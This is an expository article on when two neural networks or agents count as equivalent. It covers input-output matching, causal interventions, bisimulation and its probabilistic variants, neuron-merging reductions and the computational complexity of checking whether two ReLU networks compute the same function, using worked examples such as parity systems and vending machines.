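# When two neural networks or agents are equivalent: matching behaviour and matching responses to internal interventions

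## Two ways in which systems can match: outputs and internal causes

Two computing systems are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same output for every input in a stated set, or the same output probabilities if chance plays a part. A more demanding kind of match requires that changing a quantity inside one system has the same effect as changing the corresponding quantity inside the other. Is giving the same output for every input enough to make two systems the same in the respects that matter, or must they also respond alike to internal changes?

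Cognitive scientists faced this problem decades before today's language models, when they asked what it would take for a computer program to model a mind. In the 1980s Zenon Pylyshyn called a program weakly equivalent to a person if both computed the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if both also used the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, connect this distinction to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes from how it computes it. They note that the Turing test tests only for weak equivalence. Outputs alone cannot establish strong equivalence because, as the philosophical paper *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains, if one algorithm produces the right outputs, indefinitely many others do too, and the outputs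 are not evidence for any one of them over the rest.

### Networks, causal models and agents

A neural network is a function built from many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input numbers, and the last holds the output. Each unit after the first layer computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. It typically takes a weighted sum of those numbers and applies a fixed function to it. A common one, the ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The network's input-output function pairs each input with its output and leaves out the computation in between.

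Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a network small enough to run by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Three units in the middle compute ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output is half their sum, which always equals the larger input. On the input (5, 3), the activations are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. If the first activation is overwritten with 0 and the rest of the network runs as usual, the output is 4, which is neither input. This result can't be determined from a list of the network's inputs and outputs.

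Overwriting the activation was an intervention, and a causal model makes its effect well defined. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from certain others, called its parents. A network already has this form, with activations as variables and weights as parameters of the functions. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. In the usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(h = 0) means "set h to 0". The counterfactual response is the output the system would have given on the same input had h been 0. Researchers mostly have to guess such responses for a brain or an economy, but, as Geiger and colleagues stress, they can measure and set a network's variables exactly.

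When a system runs over many steps, its state is the information it carries from one step to the next. Together, the state and the next input determine what happens next, or the probability of each outcome. For example, a machine that reads bits one at a time and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s needs only two states. Bisimulation, a relation from theoretical computer science, compares systems state by state. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes and acts, and its policy is the rule that picks an action based on what it has observed so far. Two agents can have the same policy even if one keeps a running count of its past errors in memory and the other recounts them from a log at every step. Changing the stored count may change how the first agent acts, but it won't affect the second, which doesn't use a stored count.

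### Three bits, two wirings

Two small systems illustrate the difference between matching outputs and matching internal causes. Both take three bits and use XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

- System A computes h = x1 XOR x2, then outputs h XOR x3.
- System B computes h = x2 XOR x3, then outputs x1 XOR h.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | h in A | h in B | Output of A | Output of B | A after do(h = 0) | B after do(h = 0) |
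|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both systems compute parity, meaning they output 1 exactly when the input has an odd number of 1s. There are only eight inputs, so the matching output columns prove that the systems are behaviourally equivalent. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that comparing outputs one by one works for any finite set of inputs, but that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs match on an infinite set.

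On the input (1, 0, 0), both systems output 1, but h is 1 in A and 0 in B. If h is set to 0 in both, A outputs 0 XOR 0, which is 0, while B still outputs 1 because its h was already 0. More generally, fixing h at 0 makes A copy x3 and B copy x1, so they disagree on the four inputs where x1 and x3 differ. They disagree on the same four inputs when h is fixed at 1.

### Observing a variable and setting it

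*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) defines both standards for causal models, relative to a chosen set of variables. Two models are observationally equivalent on that set if its variables have the same joint distribution in both models when nobody intervenes. They are interventionally equivalent if the distributions also agree after every intervention that fixes the values of none, one or several of those variables. Interventional equivalence implies observational equivalence, because fixing none counts as an intervention, but the reverse does not hold.

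A and B do not quite illustrate this. If the chosen variables are the inputs and the output, A and B are equivalent in both senses, because setting an input is the same as supplying it. If h is also included, they differ even without an intervention, because on the input (1, 0, 0) h is 1 in A and 0 in B.

A third system, C, computes h = x1 XOR x2, as A does, but computes its output directly from the three inputs without using h. For every input, all the recorded variables, including h, have the same values in A and C. But if we set h to 0 on the input (1, 0, 0), A's output drops to 0 while C's stays at 1. Recording a variable can show what information it carries, but we need an intervention to find out whether the rest of the system uses that information.

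The same thing happens with continuous quantities and noise, where it is harder to spot. The following two models add numbers to an example from Bongers and colleagues. In the first, two variables affect each other: X1 is half of X2 plus noise, and X2 is half of X1 plus noise, with both noises of variance 1. In the second, X1 is noise of variance 20/9, and X2 is 0.8 times X1 plus noise of variance 0.8. If all the noise is Gaussian and independent with mean zero, both models give X1 and X2 the same joint distribution, and in data from either model X2 rises on average by 0.8 for each unit of X1. Setting X1 to 1 cuts the feedback loop in the first model, so X2 then averages 0.5, whereas in the second it averages 0.8.

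More observational data does not help distinguish models that match on observations but differ under intervention. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) notes that in brain research, where interventions are scarce, observational data alone cannot refute what a causal model implies about interventions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) quantify this limit in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their bound depends on the two candidate models that fit the observations perfectly but disagree on the largest share of the permitted interventions. In the worst case, any method that only observes must get at least half that share wrong. The bound stays above zero however large the sample, as long as two candidates differ on a situation that arises only under intervention.

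A further level, above the interventional one, compares what would have happened in a single case. Suppose X1 and a hidden variable E are independent random signs, +1 or −1. In one model X2 is the product of X1 and E, and in the other X2 is simply E. Whichever value X1 is set to, X2 is +1 half the time in both models, and Bongers and colleagues show that the two are interventionally equivalent. But in a single case, with E held fixed, changing the sign of X1 would change X2 in the first model and not in the second. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes this as the step from separate distributions, before and after an intervention, to their joint distribution under the same background conditions.

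This last gap mostly disappears for neural networks. A deterministic network has no hidden E, and an experimenter can run the same input with and without the intervention and compare the outputs directly. If the network samples its outputs at random, the experimenter also has to fix the random seed.

### Five choices behind a claim of equivalence

Whether "A and B are equivalent" is true depends on details the statement leaves out. Anyone making the claim has to specify five things, each of which can change whether the parity systems count as equivalent.

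1. The observations. Without interventions, a record of inputs and outputs cannot separate A from B. A record that includes h separates them on half the inputs.
2. The set of inputs. Suppose x1 and x3 always happen to be equal in the available data. On those four inputs A and B agree on the output, on h, and on the effect of setting h to either value.
3. The interventions. If experimenters may change only the inputs, A and B are equivalent. If they may set h, A and B are not.
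4. The map between variables. Comparing A's h with B's h was a decision, and the shared letter is no argument for it. Suppose instead that "set A's h to v" corresponds to "set B's h to v XOR x1 XOR x3". Then B's output after the intervention is v XOR x3, exactly like A's, on every input.
5. The tolerance. With h set at random, A and B agree on half of all runs. That is hopeless if every run must agree, and it passes if the bar is 50%.

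The choice of inputs causes trouble in practice because the available inputs are rarely all the possible ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 examples, each with three coloured digits whose hue tracked their numerical size. On these images, labels based on shape and labels based on hue were identical. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' outputs differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. Hue-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

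The fourth choice is more questionable than it looks. The map that makes A and B match uses the inputs x1 and x3, so part of the computation that makes B behave like A takes place in the map. Anyone who considers this cheating needs a rule about which maps to allow, and the parity systems do not provide one. Geiger and colleagues develop causal abstraction, a theory for relating a detailed causal model to a simpler one, to make such maps precise.

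Scoring an approximate match, as Geiger and colleagues define it, requires choosing a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff. The average similarity can be high even when one rare intervention has very different effects in the two systems. Geiger and colleagues cite earlier work that uses the largest discrepancy instead.

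The kind of match someone needs depends on its purpose. An engineer who replaces a large network with a copy that costs less to run may need only matching outputs on the inputs the copy will meet. But if a safety monitor reads one of the old network's activations, or operators steer the network by overwriting one, matching outputs do not guarantee that the monitor or the steering will work on the copy. Internals also matter to auditors who look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour, and to researchers who assess whether a machine might be conscious. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider behaviour compromised as evidence of consciousness, because a system trained on human text reproduces the outward signs of experience whether or not it has any.

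People who explain networks can move from one claim to the other without noticing. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple, readable model to a network's outputs on inputs near the one being explained. It needs no access to the network's internals, which its designers count as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues observe that it therefore gives the same explanation for any two models with identical behaviour. It would give the same explanation for A and B, although x1 reaches the output through h in A and bypasses h in B.

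## Bisimulation: matching two systems move by move

The parity systems A and B read one input, give one output and stop. Vending machines, network protocols and chatbots keep running, and what they can do next depends on what has already happened. Computer scientists usually describe such a system as a labelled transition system, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a list of transitions. Each transition takes the system from one state to another through one action. The textbook *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) likens a labelled transition system to an automaton with no marked initial or final states.

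An outside observer sees only the actions. If a state has two transitions with the same action that lead to different states, the observer can neither control nor see which one the system follows. A system with such states is nondeterministic.

### Two vending machines

In machine V, a coin unlocks two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee. In machine W, the coin falls into one of two slots inside the casing. One slot unlocks only the tea button and the other only the coffee button.

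- V has the transitions v0 –coin→ v1, v1 –tea→ v2 and v1 –coffee→ v2.
- W has the transitions w0 –coin→ w1, w0 –coin→ w2, w1 –tea→ w3 and w2 –coffee→ w3.

A trace is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its starting state, and two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same traces. V and W are trace equivalent because both can take a coin, take a coin and give tea, or take a coin and give coffee. But a customer who wants tea can always get it from V, while W gives tea only if the coin lands in the right slot.

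Trace equivalence can miss worse faults than this, such as a system getting stuck. In *Generalizing determinization from automata to coalgebras* (2013), one of the trace-equivalent systems can get stuck after its first action. A vending machine with this fault would sometimes take the coin and give nothing, but it would still have the same traces as V, because "coin" on its own is also a trace of V. Comparing only complete traces, after which a system can do nothing more, distinguishes this machine from V but does not distinguish V from W. Distinguishing V from W requires comparing the stages at which choices occur, which is how *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) explains the idea behind bisimulation.

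### The two matching conditions

Bisimulation grew out of a one-way notion, simulation, which the computer scientist Robin Milner defined for programs in a 1971 paper that *where simulation came from* (2025) discusses. A relation between the states of two systems is a simulation if the second system can copy every move of the first and end up in a related state. A bisimulation is a relation that works in both directions. Whenever it relates s to t, two conditions hold:

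1. Forth: if s can go to s′ by an action a, then t can go by the same action a to some t′, and the relation holds between s′ and t′.
2. Back: if t can go to t′ by an action a, then s can go by the same action a to some s′, and the relation holds between s′ and t′.

Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation relates them, and two systems are bisimilar if their starting states are.

V can simulate W, because if W moves to w1 or w2 when the coin drops, V can move to v1, where it can give whichever drink W gives. But W can't simulate V. When V moves to v1, W has to move to w1 or w2, and each lacks one of the two drinks v1 offers. V and W are therefore not bisimilar.

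Even simulations in both directions are not enough. Let U be a copy of V in which the coin sometimes jams, leaving U in a state with no further moves. V can simulate U, since the jammed state has no moves for V to match, and U can simulate V by using its working branch. But if U takes a coin and jams, V can only match that move by going to v1, from which it can give tea, and the jammed U can't match that.

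Computer scientists often present bisimulation as a game. In each round, an attacker picks either system and makes a move in it, and a defender must respond with the same action in the other. The attacker may switch systems between rounds. Two systems are bisimilar exactly when the defender can keep responding forever, or until neither system has a move left. The attacker can win against U by making it jam, then switching to V and making a move that the jammed U can't match.

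Robin Milner recalled that the computer scientist David Park arrived at bisimulation while living in Milner's house and reading Milner's book (Alcatel-Lucent, *Robin Milner, 1934-2010*, 2011). *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) reports that researchers in modal logic and in set theory discovered the same idea at roughly the same time.

### Finding the bisimilar states

For a finite system, an algorithm called partition refinement can find the relation without guessing. It starts with all states in one block, treating them as equivalent, and splits them whenever it finds a difference. Two states stay in the same block only if, for every action, they can reach the same blocks of the previous round. To compare V and W, we pool their seven states.

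| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {v0, v1, v2, w0, w1, w2, w3} | None yet |
| 1 | {v0, w0}, {v1}, {w1}, {w2}, {v2, w3} | The states offer different actions |
| 2 | {v0}, {w0}, {v1}, {w1}, {w2}, {v2, w3} | A coin leads from v0 to the block of v1, and from w0 to the blocks of w1 and w2 |
| 3 | As in round 2 | None, so the algorithm stops |

The starting states v0 and w0 end in different blocks, so the machines are not bisimilar. The final states v2 and w3 are bisimilar, since neither can make a move. Each round checks one move further ahead. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (2023) proves, for its version of the algorithm, that the blocks after round i contain the states that can match each other for i moves. That is why v0 and w0 are still in the same block after round 1, which checks only that both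 accept a coin.

For a system with n states and m transitions, the procedure stops after at most n rounds, according to *Partition Refinement for Bisimilarity in CCP* (2012). *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) gives a worst-case running time proportional to mn for an early algorithm by Kanellakis and Smolka, and to m log n for the widely used one by Paige and Tarjan. Merging the states in each final block gives a smaller system with the same behaviour. Researchers have adapted this idea to merge neurons inside a network. They have also used it to simplify the decision problems that agents face, by requiring rewards to match as well.

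### Telling states apart with formulas

When two states are not bisimilar, the difference usually has a short description. Hennessy–Milner logic builds such descriptions from "true", "not", "and", and a formula ⟨a⟩φ, which holds in a state if action a can lead from it to some state where φ holds. The formula ⟨coin⟩(⟨tea⟩true and ⟨coffee⟩true) is false in w0 but holds in v0, where a coin can lead to a state that offers both drinks.

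By the Hennessy–Milner theorem, two states of an image-finite system are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of the logic. A system is image-finite if each action leads from each state to only finitely many states. *Positive Hennessy-Milner Logic for Branching Bisimulation* (2022) states the theorem for these systems.

The proof shows that "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas, s goes to s′ by action a, and t has no matching move. Then for each of the states t1 to tn that t can reach by a, some formula holds in s′ and fails in that state. Joining these n formulas with "and" and putting ⟨a⟩ in front gives a formula that holds in s and fails in t, which contradicts the assumption. *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library* (2026) carries out this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer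 checks every step of a proof.

If t could reach infinitely many states by a, the joined formula might be infinitely long, which the logic doesn't allow. *Bisimulation and Hennessy-Milner Logic for Generalized Synchronization Trees* (2017) notes that Hennessy and Milner knew the theorem fails in this case. For example, suppose pressing "start" on a clock makes it tick some finite number of times and stop, and every finite number is possible. A second clock has the same options, plus one in which it ticks forever. Any one formula describes only a fixed number of moves ahead, so no formula separates the clocks. But they are not bisimilar, because when the second clock enters its endless branch, the first can only match it with a branch that has some finite number of ticks, and it eventually runs out.

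To test the vending-machine formula, someone has to try both tea and coffee from the same state after the same coin, so watching the machines is not enough. The test requires copying the machine in that state or rewinding it, which is easy with software but hard with a vending machine.

### Determinism removes the difference

A system is deterministic if each action leads from each state to at most one next state. In *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains*, Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman (2021) study deterministic systems in which an agent receives an observation in every state. Their version of bisimulation adds a third condition, that related states give the same observation, and their traces record both actions and observations. They prove that trace equivalence and bisimilarity coincide for these systems.

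Bisimilar systems have the same traces, since each can copy the other's moves. The converse holds when each action has at most one possible result in any state. To prove this, we relate two states whenever they have the same traces. Suppose s and s′ are related, and action a takes s to t and s′ to t′. Because a has only one possible result in s, the traces of t are the traces of s that begin with a, with that first step removed. The same holds for t′ and s′, so t and t′ have the same traces and are also related. The argument fails for W because its traces allow either tea or coffee after the coin, but no single state of W offers both.

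An ordinary feed-forward network is deterministic. We can describe it as a transition system with one action for each input. Each action leads to a state in which the observer sees the output. Bisimilarity then requires only that two networks give the same output for every input, which is behavioural equivalence. The parity systems A and B are bisimilar in this sense, although they compute h differently. Treating each layer as a separate step makes no difference as long as the activations are hidden. If the activations count as observations, the comparison again needs a map between the two networks' variables.

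For deterministic systems that run over many steps, bisimulation is still useful as a method of proof. For example, we can compare the two-state parity machine from the previous section, whose states we call "even" and "odd", with a machine that stores two bits, both 0 at the start, and reports "odd" when they differ. When the second machine reads a 1, it flips the second bit if the two are equal and the first bit if they differ, so it cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10. When it reads a 0, it changes nothing. We relate 00 and 11 to "even", and 01 and 10 to "odd". There are four related pairs and two possible inputs, so eight checks prove that the machines agree on every sequence of bits, which we could not prove by comparing outputs one sequence at a time because there are infinitely many sequences.

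Two machines can be proved bisimilar and still work differently inside. Bolander and colleagues describe a switch in one room and a lamp in the next, with an agent that can see the lamp only from the lamp's room. The switch might control the lamp directly. Or the circuit might also contain a movement detector, so that the lamp is on only when the switch is on and the agent is in the lamp's room. The two wirings are bisimilar, so the agent cannot find out which one is real, however it flips the switch and walks between the rooms.

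### Random choices made early or late

Bisimulation separates systems with equal outputs when a hidden random choice affects what comes next. In *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing* (1989), Larsen and Skou extended the idea to systems that move at random. *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi* (2014) states their condition for a relation that sorts all states into equivalence classes. Let P(s, l, E) be the probability of a move labelled l from state s into class E. The relation is a probabilistic bisimulation if P(s, l, E) = P(t, l, E) for every label l and class E whenever s and t are in the same class.

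Consider two systems that each print two letters.

- The early system prints "a" and, with equal probability, enters a state that always prints "x" or a state that always prints "y".
- The late system prints "a" and enters a state that prints "x" or "y" with equal probability.

Both systems print "ax" half the time and "ay" half the time. Every sequence of labels has the same probability in both, so they are trace equivalent in the probabilistic sense used in *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024). But the late system's middle state can print either "x" or "y", while one of the early system's middle states can print only "x" and the other only "y", so the three states belong to three different classes. The late system prints "a" and moves to the class of its own middle state with probability 1, and the early system moves to that class with probability 0, so the systems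 are not bisimilar.

An experimenter who can copy a running system can observe this difference. The experimenter pauses each system after "a", makes ten copies of it, and lets each copy continue with fresh randomness. The ten copies of the early system all print the same letter, while those of the late system do so with probability 1/512.

Exact equality is a demanding requirement for systems whose probabilities are estimated or trained. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) studies an approximate form of bisimulation that tolerates an error of ε at each move. If two systems match in this sense, their probabilities for any set of k-move traces differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With an error of 1% per move, this bound is about 10% after 10 moves and 63% after 100, so a close match at each move is only a weak guarantee about long runs.

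### Text generators

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the generator picks one at random and appends it. If only the text carries over from one step to the next, the random choice has no hidden effects, and the current state and the chosen token together determine the next state.

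Two such generators that give every text the same probability are also bisimilar. The probability of "x" after "a" is the probability that a text starts with "ax" divided by the probability that it starts with "a". The two generators agree on both, so they agree on the probability of "x" after "a". The same division works after any text that has a nonzero probability, so we can relate the states that the two generators reach after the same text. This fits a general result in *Trace semantics via determinization for probabilistic transition systems* (2018) that bisimilarity and trace equivalence coincide if every state has an output and every action leads to exactly one next state. Here the action is the token, and the output is the list of probabilities for the next token.

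Such a model may still have activations that represent a plan for the rest of the sentence. But it computes those activations from the text, so copying the text also copies the plan, and the activations can't hold a random choice that isn't already in the text. The difference between choosing early and choosing late reappears if the generator stores something random that the observer doesn't see. For example, it might choose "x" or "y" in hidden notes and then print only the final answer.

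The result also depends on what counts as a state. Larsen and Skou's definition relates single states, while the variant in Hermanns, Krčál and Křetínský's *Probabilistic Bisimulation* relates probability distributions over states. After "a", someone who can't see inside the early system should give each of its two hidden states a probability of one half. That mixture gives "x" and "y" the same probabilities as the late system's middle state does, so the two systems differ only if we treat the hidden plan, rather than the mixture, as the state.

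### Interventions as extra moves

So far every move has been something the system does in normal operation. We can also add moves in which an experimenter changes the system. For example, we can add the move "set the first bit to 0" to the two-bit parity machine. This move leaves 00 unchanged, so the machine still outputs "even", but it takes 11 to 01, where the machine outputs "odd". The earlier relation matched both 00 and 11 with the state "even" of the two-state machine. No move from "even" can match both results, so the machines are no longer bisimilar.

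Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, build interventions into a general definition. Each component of their systems has a set of possible behaviours and a rule that determines its next behaviour from its current one and those of certain other components. An intervention permanently replaces the rules of some components. Fixing a component at a constant value, as in the do-notation of causal models, is a special case.

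In one of their small examples, a component cycles through three behaviours, and another switches on only if the first is in the second stage of the cycle. An intervention that holds the first component at its initial stage therefore keeps the other from ever switching on. A larger example models a website with a user database, a login service and a front end. Forcing the database to respond correctly guarantees that the front end recovers from an error, as does making the front end serve stored pages, but making the profile service return old data does not.

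Two systems are bisimilar under intervention if they meet the following conditions:

1. The same basic statements are true of both in their current states.
2. Each can match every ordinary move of the other, and the resulting states are again bisimilar.
3. For every intervention on one, there is an intervention on the other such that the two changed systems are again bisimilar under intervention.

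Chakraborty and colleagues prove a counterpart of the Hennessy–Milner theorem. Their logic can express what is possible after a move, what is possible after some intervention, and how a system splits into two parts that meet only at a shared interface. Systems that are bisimilar under intervention satisfy the same formulas, so an engineer who has established the match can answer questions such as "is there a change after which the front end can't fail?" on whichever system is easier to analyse. Conversely, two systems that satisfy the same formulas without the splitting operator are bisimilar under intervention, provided that both have finitely many components and behaviours. As before, finiteness is needed because the proof joins one formula for each possible intervention.

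As written, the third condition lets any intervention on one system match any intervention on the other, even one that targets a different component. So if repairing the database is the cheapest remedy in one system, the other may need a more expensive one. Only the basic statements link particular components across the two systems. In this framework, they can name a component and its behaviour, as in "the front end shows an error".

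The parity systems show how these names affect matching. On the input (1, 0, 0), setting h to 0 in A changes its output to 0. If the basic statements mention only the output, B can match this move by setting its h to 1, which also gives 0. If they also mention h, A and B fail to match before any intervention, because their values of h differ.

Training doesn't name the parts of a neural network the way engineers name the parts of a website. The fifth unit in a layer of one network need not do the same job as the fifth unit in another, and a quantity that one network stores in a single unit may be spread across many units in the other. We can't infer these names from outputs either. Bolander and colleagues describe a door that opens on the second knock and closes on the next, with one hidden bit that records whether anyone has knocked since the door last closed. They find four bisimilar models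 that use this bit in different ways, so an agent that only knocks and watches can never learn what either value of the bit means.

The finiteness condition is a further obstacle, because a network's activations are usually modelled as real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. Chakraborty and colleagues leave learning-enabled AI systems to future work, which they expect to be a substantial research programme. To apply their definition to two trained networks, someone would first have to specify which variables correspond and which intervention on one network matches an intervention on the other.

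## Checking whether a network computes the same function as another system

Partition refinement shrinks a system by merging states that can match each other's transitions. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies the same idea to the units in a neural network. If two units in a layer always have the same activation, one unit can replace both without changing the network's outputs. The task is to find such units from the weights alone.

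### Merging neurons

Before a unit applies its activation function, such as ReLU, it adds a constant called its bias to the weighted sum of the activations below. Prabhakar sorts the units of each layer into groups and calls the grouping a bisimulation if any two units in the same group meet three conditions:

1. They have the same activation function.
2. They have the same bias.
3. For each group in the layer below, the weights they receive from that group add up to the same total.

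The reduced network has one unit for each group. This unit copies its activation function and bias from any member of the group. Its incoming weight from a group below is the sum of that member's incoming weights from that group. The choice of member doesn't matter because these values are the same for all members.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, h1 and h2, which both compute ReLU(x1 − x2). Its output is 2h1 + 3h2. The twin units meet all three conditions, so a single unit h with outgoing weight 2 + 3 = 5 can replace them. On the input (3, 1), each twin has activation 2, so the original network outputs 4 + 6 = 10. The reduced network also outputs 5 × 2 = 10.

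The proof that outputs never change works layer by layer, starting at the inputs, where each input is in a group of its own. Suppose that, in one layer, all members of each group have equal activations. A unit in the next layer multiplies those activations by its weights and adds the results, so only its total weight from each group matters. Two units with the same total weight from every group, the same bias and the same activation function therefore have equal activations, and the merged unit computes the same number.

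Two units can merge even if their individual incoming weights differ. In Prabhakar's example, one unit receives weights 1 and 3 from a merged pair, and another receives 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the two units can merge. Their outgoing weights don't matter, which is the reverse of ordinary bisimulation, where states are matched by where they can go.

The reduced network also responds correctly to some interventions. If we set both twins to v, the original outputs 5v, and so does the reduced network when we set h to v. But if we set only h1 to 0 on the input (3, 1), the original outputs 6. To get 6 from the reduced network, we would have to set h to 1.2, and the value needed to match the original changes with the input. Merging therefore preserves the network's output on every input, but not the interventions that treat members of a group differently.

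For a network with n units and m weights, Prabhakar's algorithm, a form of partition refinement, finds the coarsest possible grouping of units in time at most proportional to g(m + n log n), where g is the number of units in the reduced network. We can also use it to compare two networks by combining them into one network with shared inputs. If the algorithm puts their output units in the same group, the two networks compute the same function.

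### Merging units that almost match

Few units in a trained network are likely to match exactly, so Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which biases and total weights may differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.2, a unit with incoming weight 0.8 can merge with one whose weight is 1.0, but the result now depends on which of them supplies the merged unit's weight. There may also be no single best grouping. A third unit with weight 1.2 could merge with the 1.0 unit, but all three could not share a group because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by more than δ.

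Small mismatches grow as they pass through the layers. For a network with k layers after the input, Prabhakar's proof bounds the difference between the original and reduced outputs by

b × ((2a)^k − 1) / (2a − 1).

The printed theorem has 2/a in place of the first 2a, but the recursion in the proof gives 2a. For ReLU networks, a is the number of units in the widest layer times the size of the largest weight. The quantity b is the new error that a layer can add, which is proportional to δ and grows with the number of groups and the size of the activations. An error of ε in one layer becomes at most 2aε + b in the next. The factor of 2 arises because two activations each within ε of the merged value can be 2ε apart.

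If the widest layer has 100 units and no weight is larger than 0.5, then a is 50 and the bound grows about a hundredfold with each layer, reaching 10,101 times b after three layers. The real error may be far smaller because errors can cancel, but Prabhakar left experiments on large networks to future work.

### The same function with different weights

Two networks can compute the same function even if none of their units match. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and ½[ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)] both equal x for every x. The hidden units have incoming weights 1 and −1 in the first network and 2 and −2 in the second, so the merging algorithm puts all four in different groups and doesn't match the outputs. A match proves that two networks compute the same function, but they may still do so without a match.

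These two networks differ by a rescaling. For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) equals λ times ReLU(z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's function. Here λ is 2. We can also permute the units of a layer, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. These symmetries of the weights are easy to remove before a comparison, for example by rescaling each unit's incoming weights to a standard length and then sorting the units.

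In networks with one hidden layer, these are usually the only symmetries. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, cite earlier work that proved this for generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences. Deeper networks have more. One mechanism that Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe reverses the sign of a unit's input and corrects the result elsewhere. Suppose a layer receives two activations, p and q, from the ReLU units below it, so neither is negative. The following two networks then have the same output:

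- Network M outputs ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(2p + 3q).
- Network N outputs ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(3p + 2q).

If p = 2 and q = 1, M computes 1 + 7 and N computes 0 + 8. The outputs agree in general because ReLU(p − q) equals ReLU(q − p) + p − q, and N's second unit can include the p − q term because its input is never negative. No permutation or rescaling turns M into N. They also respond differently to interventions. When p = 2 and q = 1, setting the first unit to 0 lowers M's output from 8 to 7 but leaves N's at 8.

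*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two networks that compute the same function, one with two hidden layers and the other with one. Permutation and rescaling preserve the number of layers, so they can't turn one network into the other. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which the weights of each pair of consecutive layers are unique up to permutation and rescaling, but those of the whole network are not. Checking a network piece by piece can therefore miss a symmetry of the whole network.

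Whether a network has such extra symmetries depends on its weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that the weight settings without them form a set of positive measure, so randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of having none. It also describes four mechanisms that produce these symmetries at other weight settings.

### The difficulty of exact checking

A complete test has to compare the functions themselves, whatever the weights look like. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, determine how hard this is for feed-forward ReLU networks with rational weights, when the inputs can be any real numbers:

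- If both networks have one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide whether they compute the same function in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the networks' size.
- If both have L hidden layers, for any fixed L of at least 2, the problem is coNP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

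Both proofs subtract one network from the other, giving a network that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when the two agree. With one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can decide whether this difference is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. If it isn't affine, the two networks compute different functions. An affine difference with n inputs is 0 everywhere if it is 0 at n + 1 suitably placed points, so checking those points is enough to decide whether the networks agree.

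With two hidden layers, a network can encode a logical puzzle. Take the formula "x1 is false, and at least one of x1 and x2 is true", and write d(x) for the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The corresponding network computes

ReLU(1/3 − d(x1) − d(x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)).

The d terms penalise inputs that aren't 0 or 1, and the two inner ReLU terms each penalise a violated part of the formula. The output is 1/3 at (0, 1), which satisfies the formula, and 0 at the other three combinations of 0 and 1. If a formula has no solution, its network outputs 0 for all real inputs. So a fast test of whether a network equals the zero function would also quickly determine whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

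*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two ReLU networks differ by less than ε on every permitted input is also coNP-complete, so allowing a tolerance doesn't make the worst case easier. But particular networks may be much easier to check. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for three-layer networks with generic weights and what they call a bottleneck architecture.

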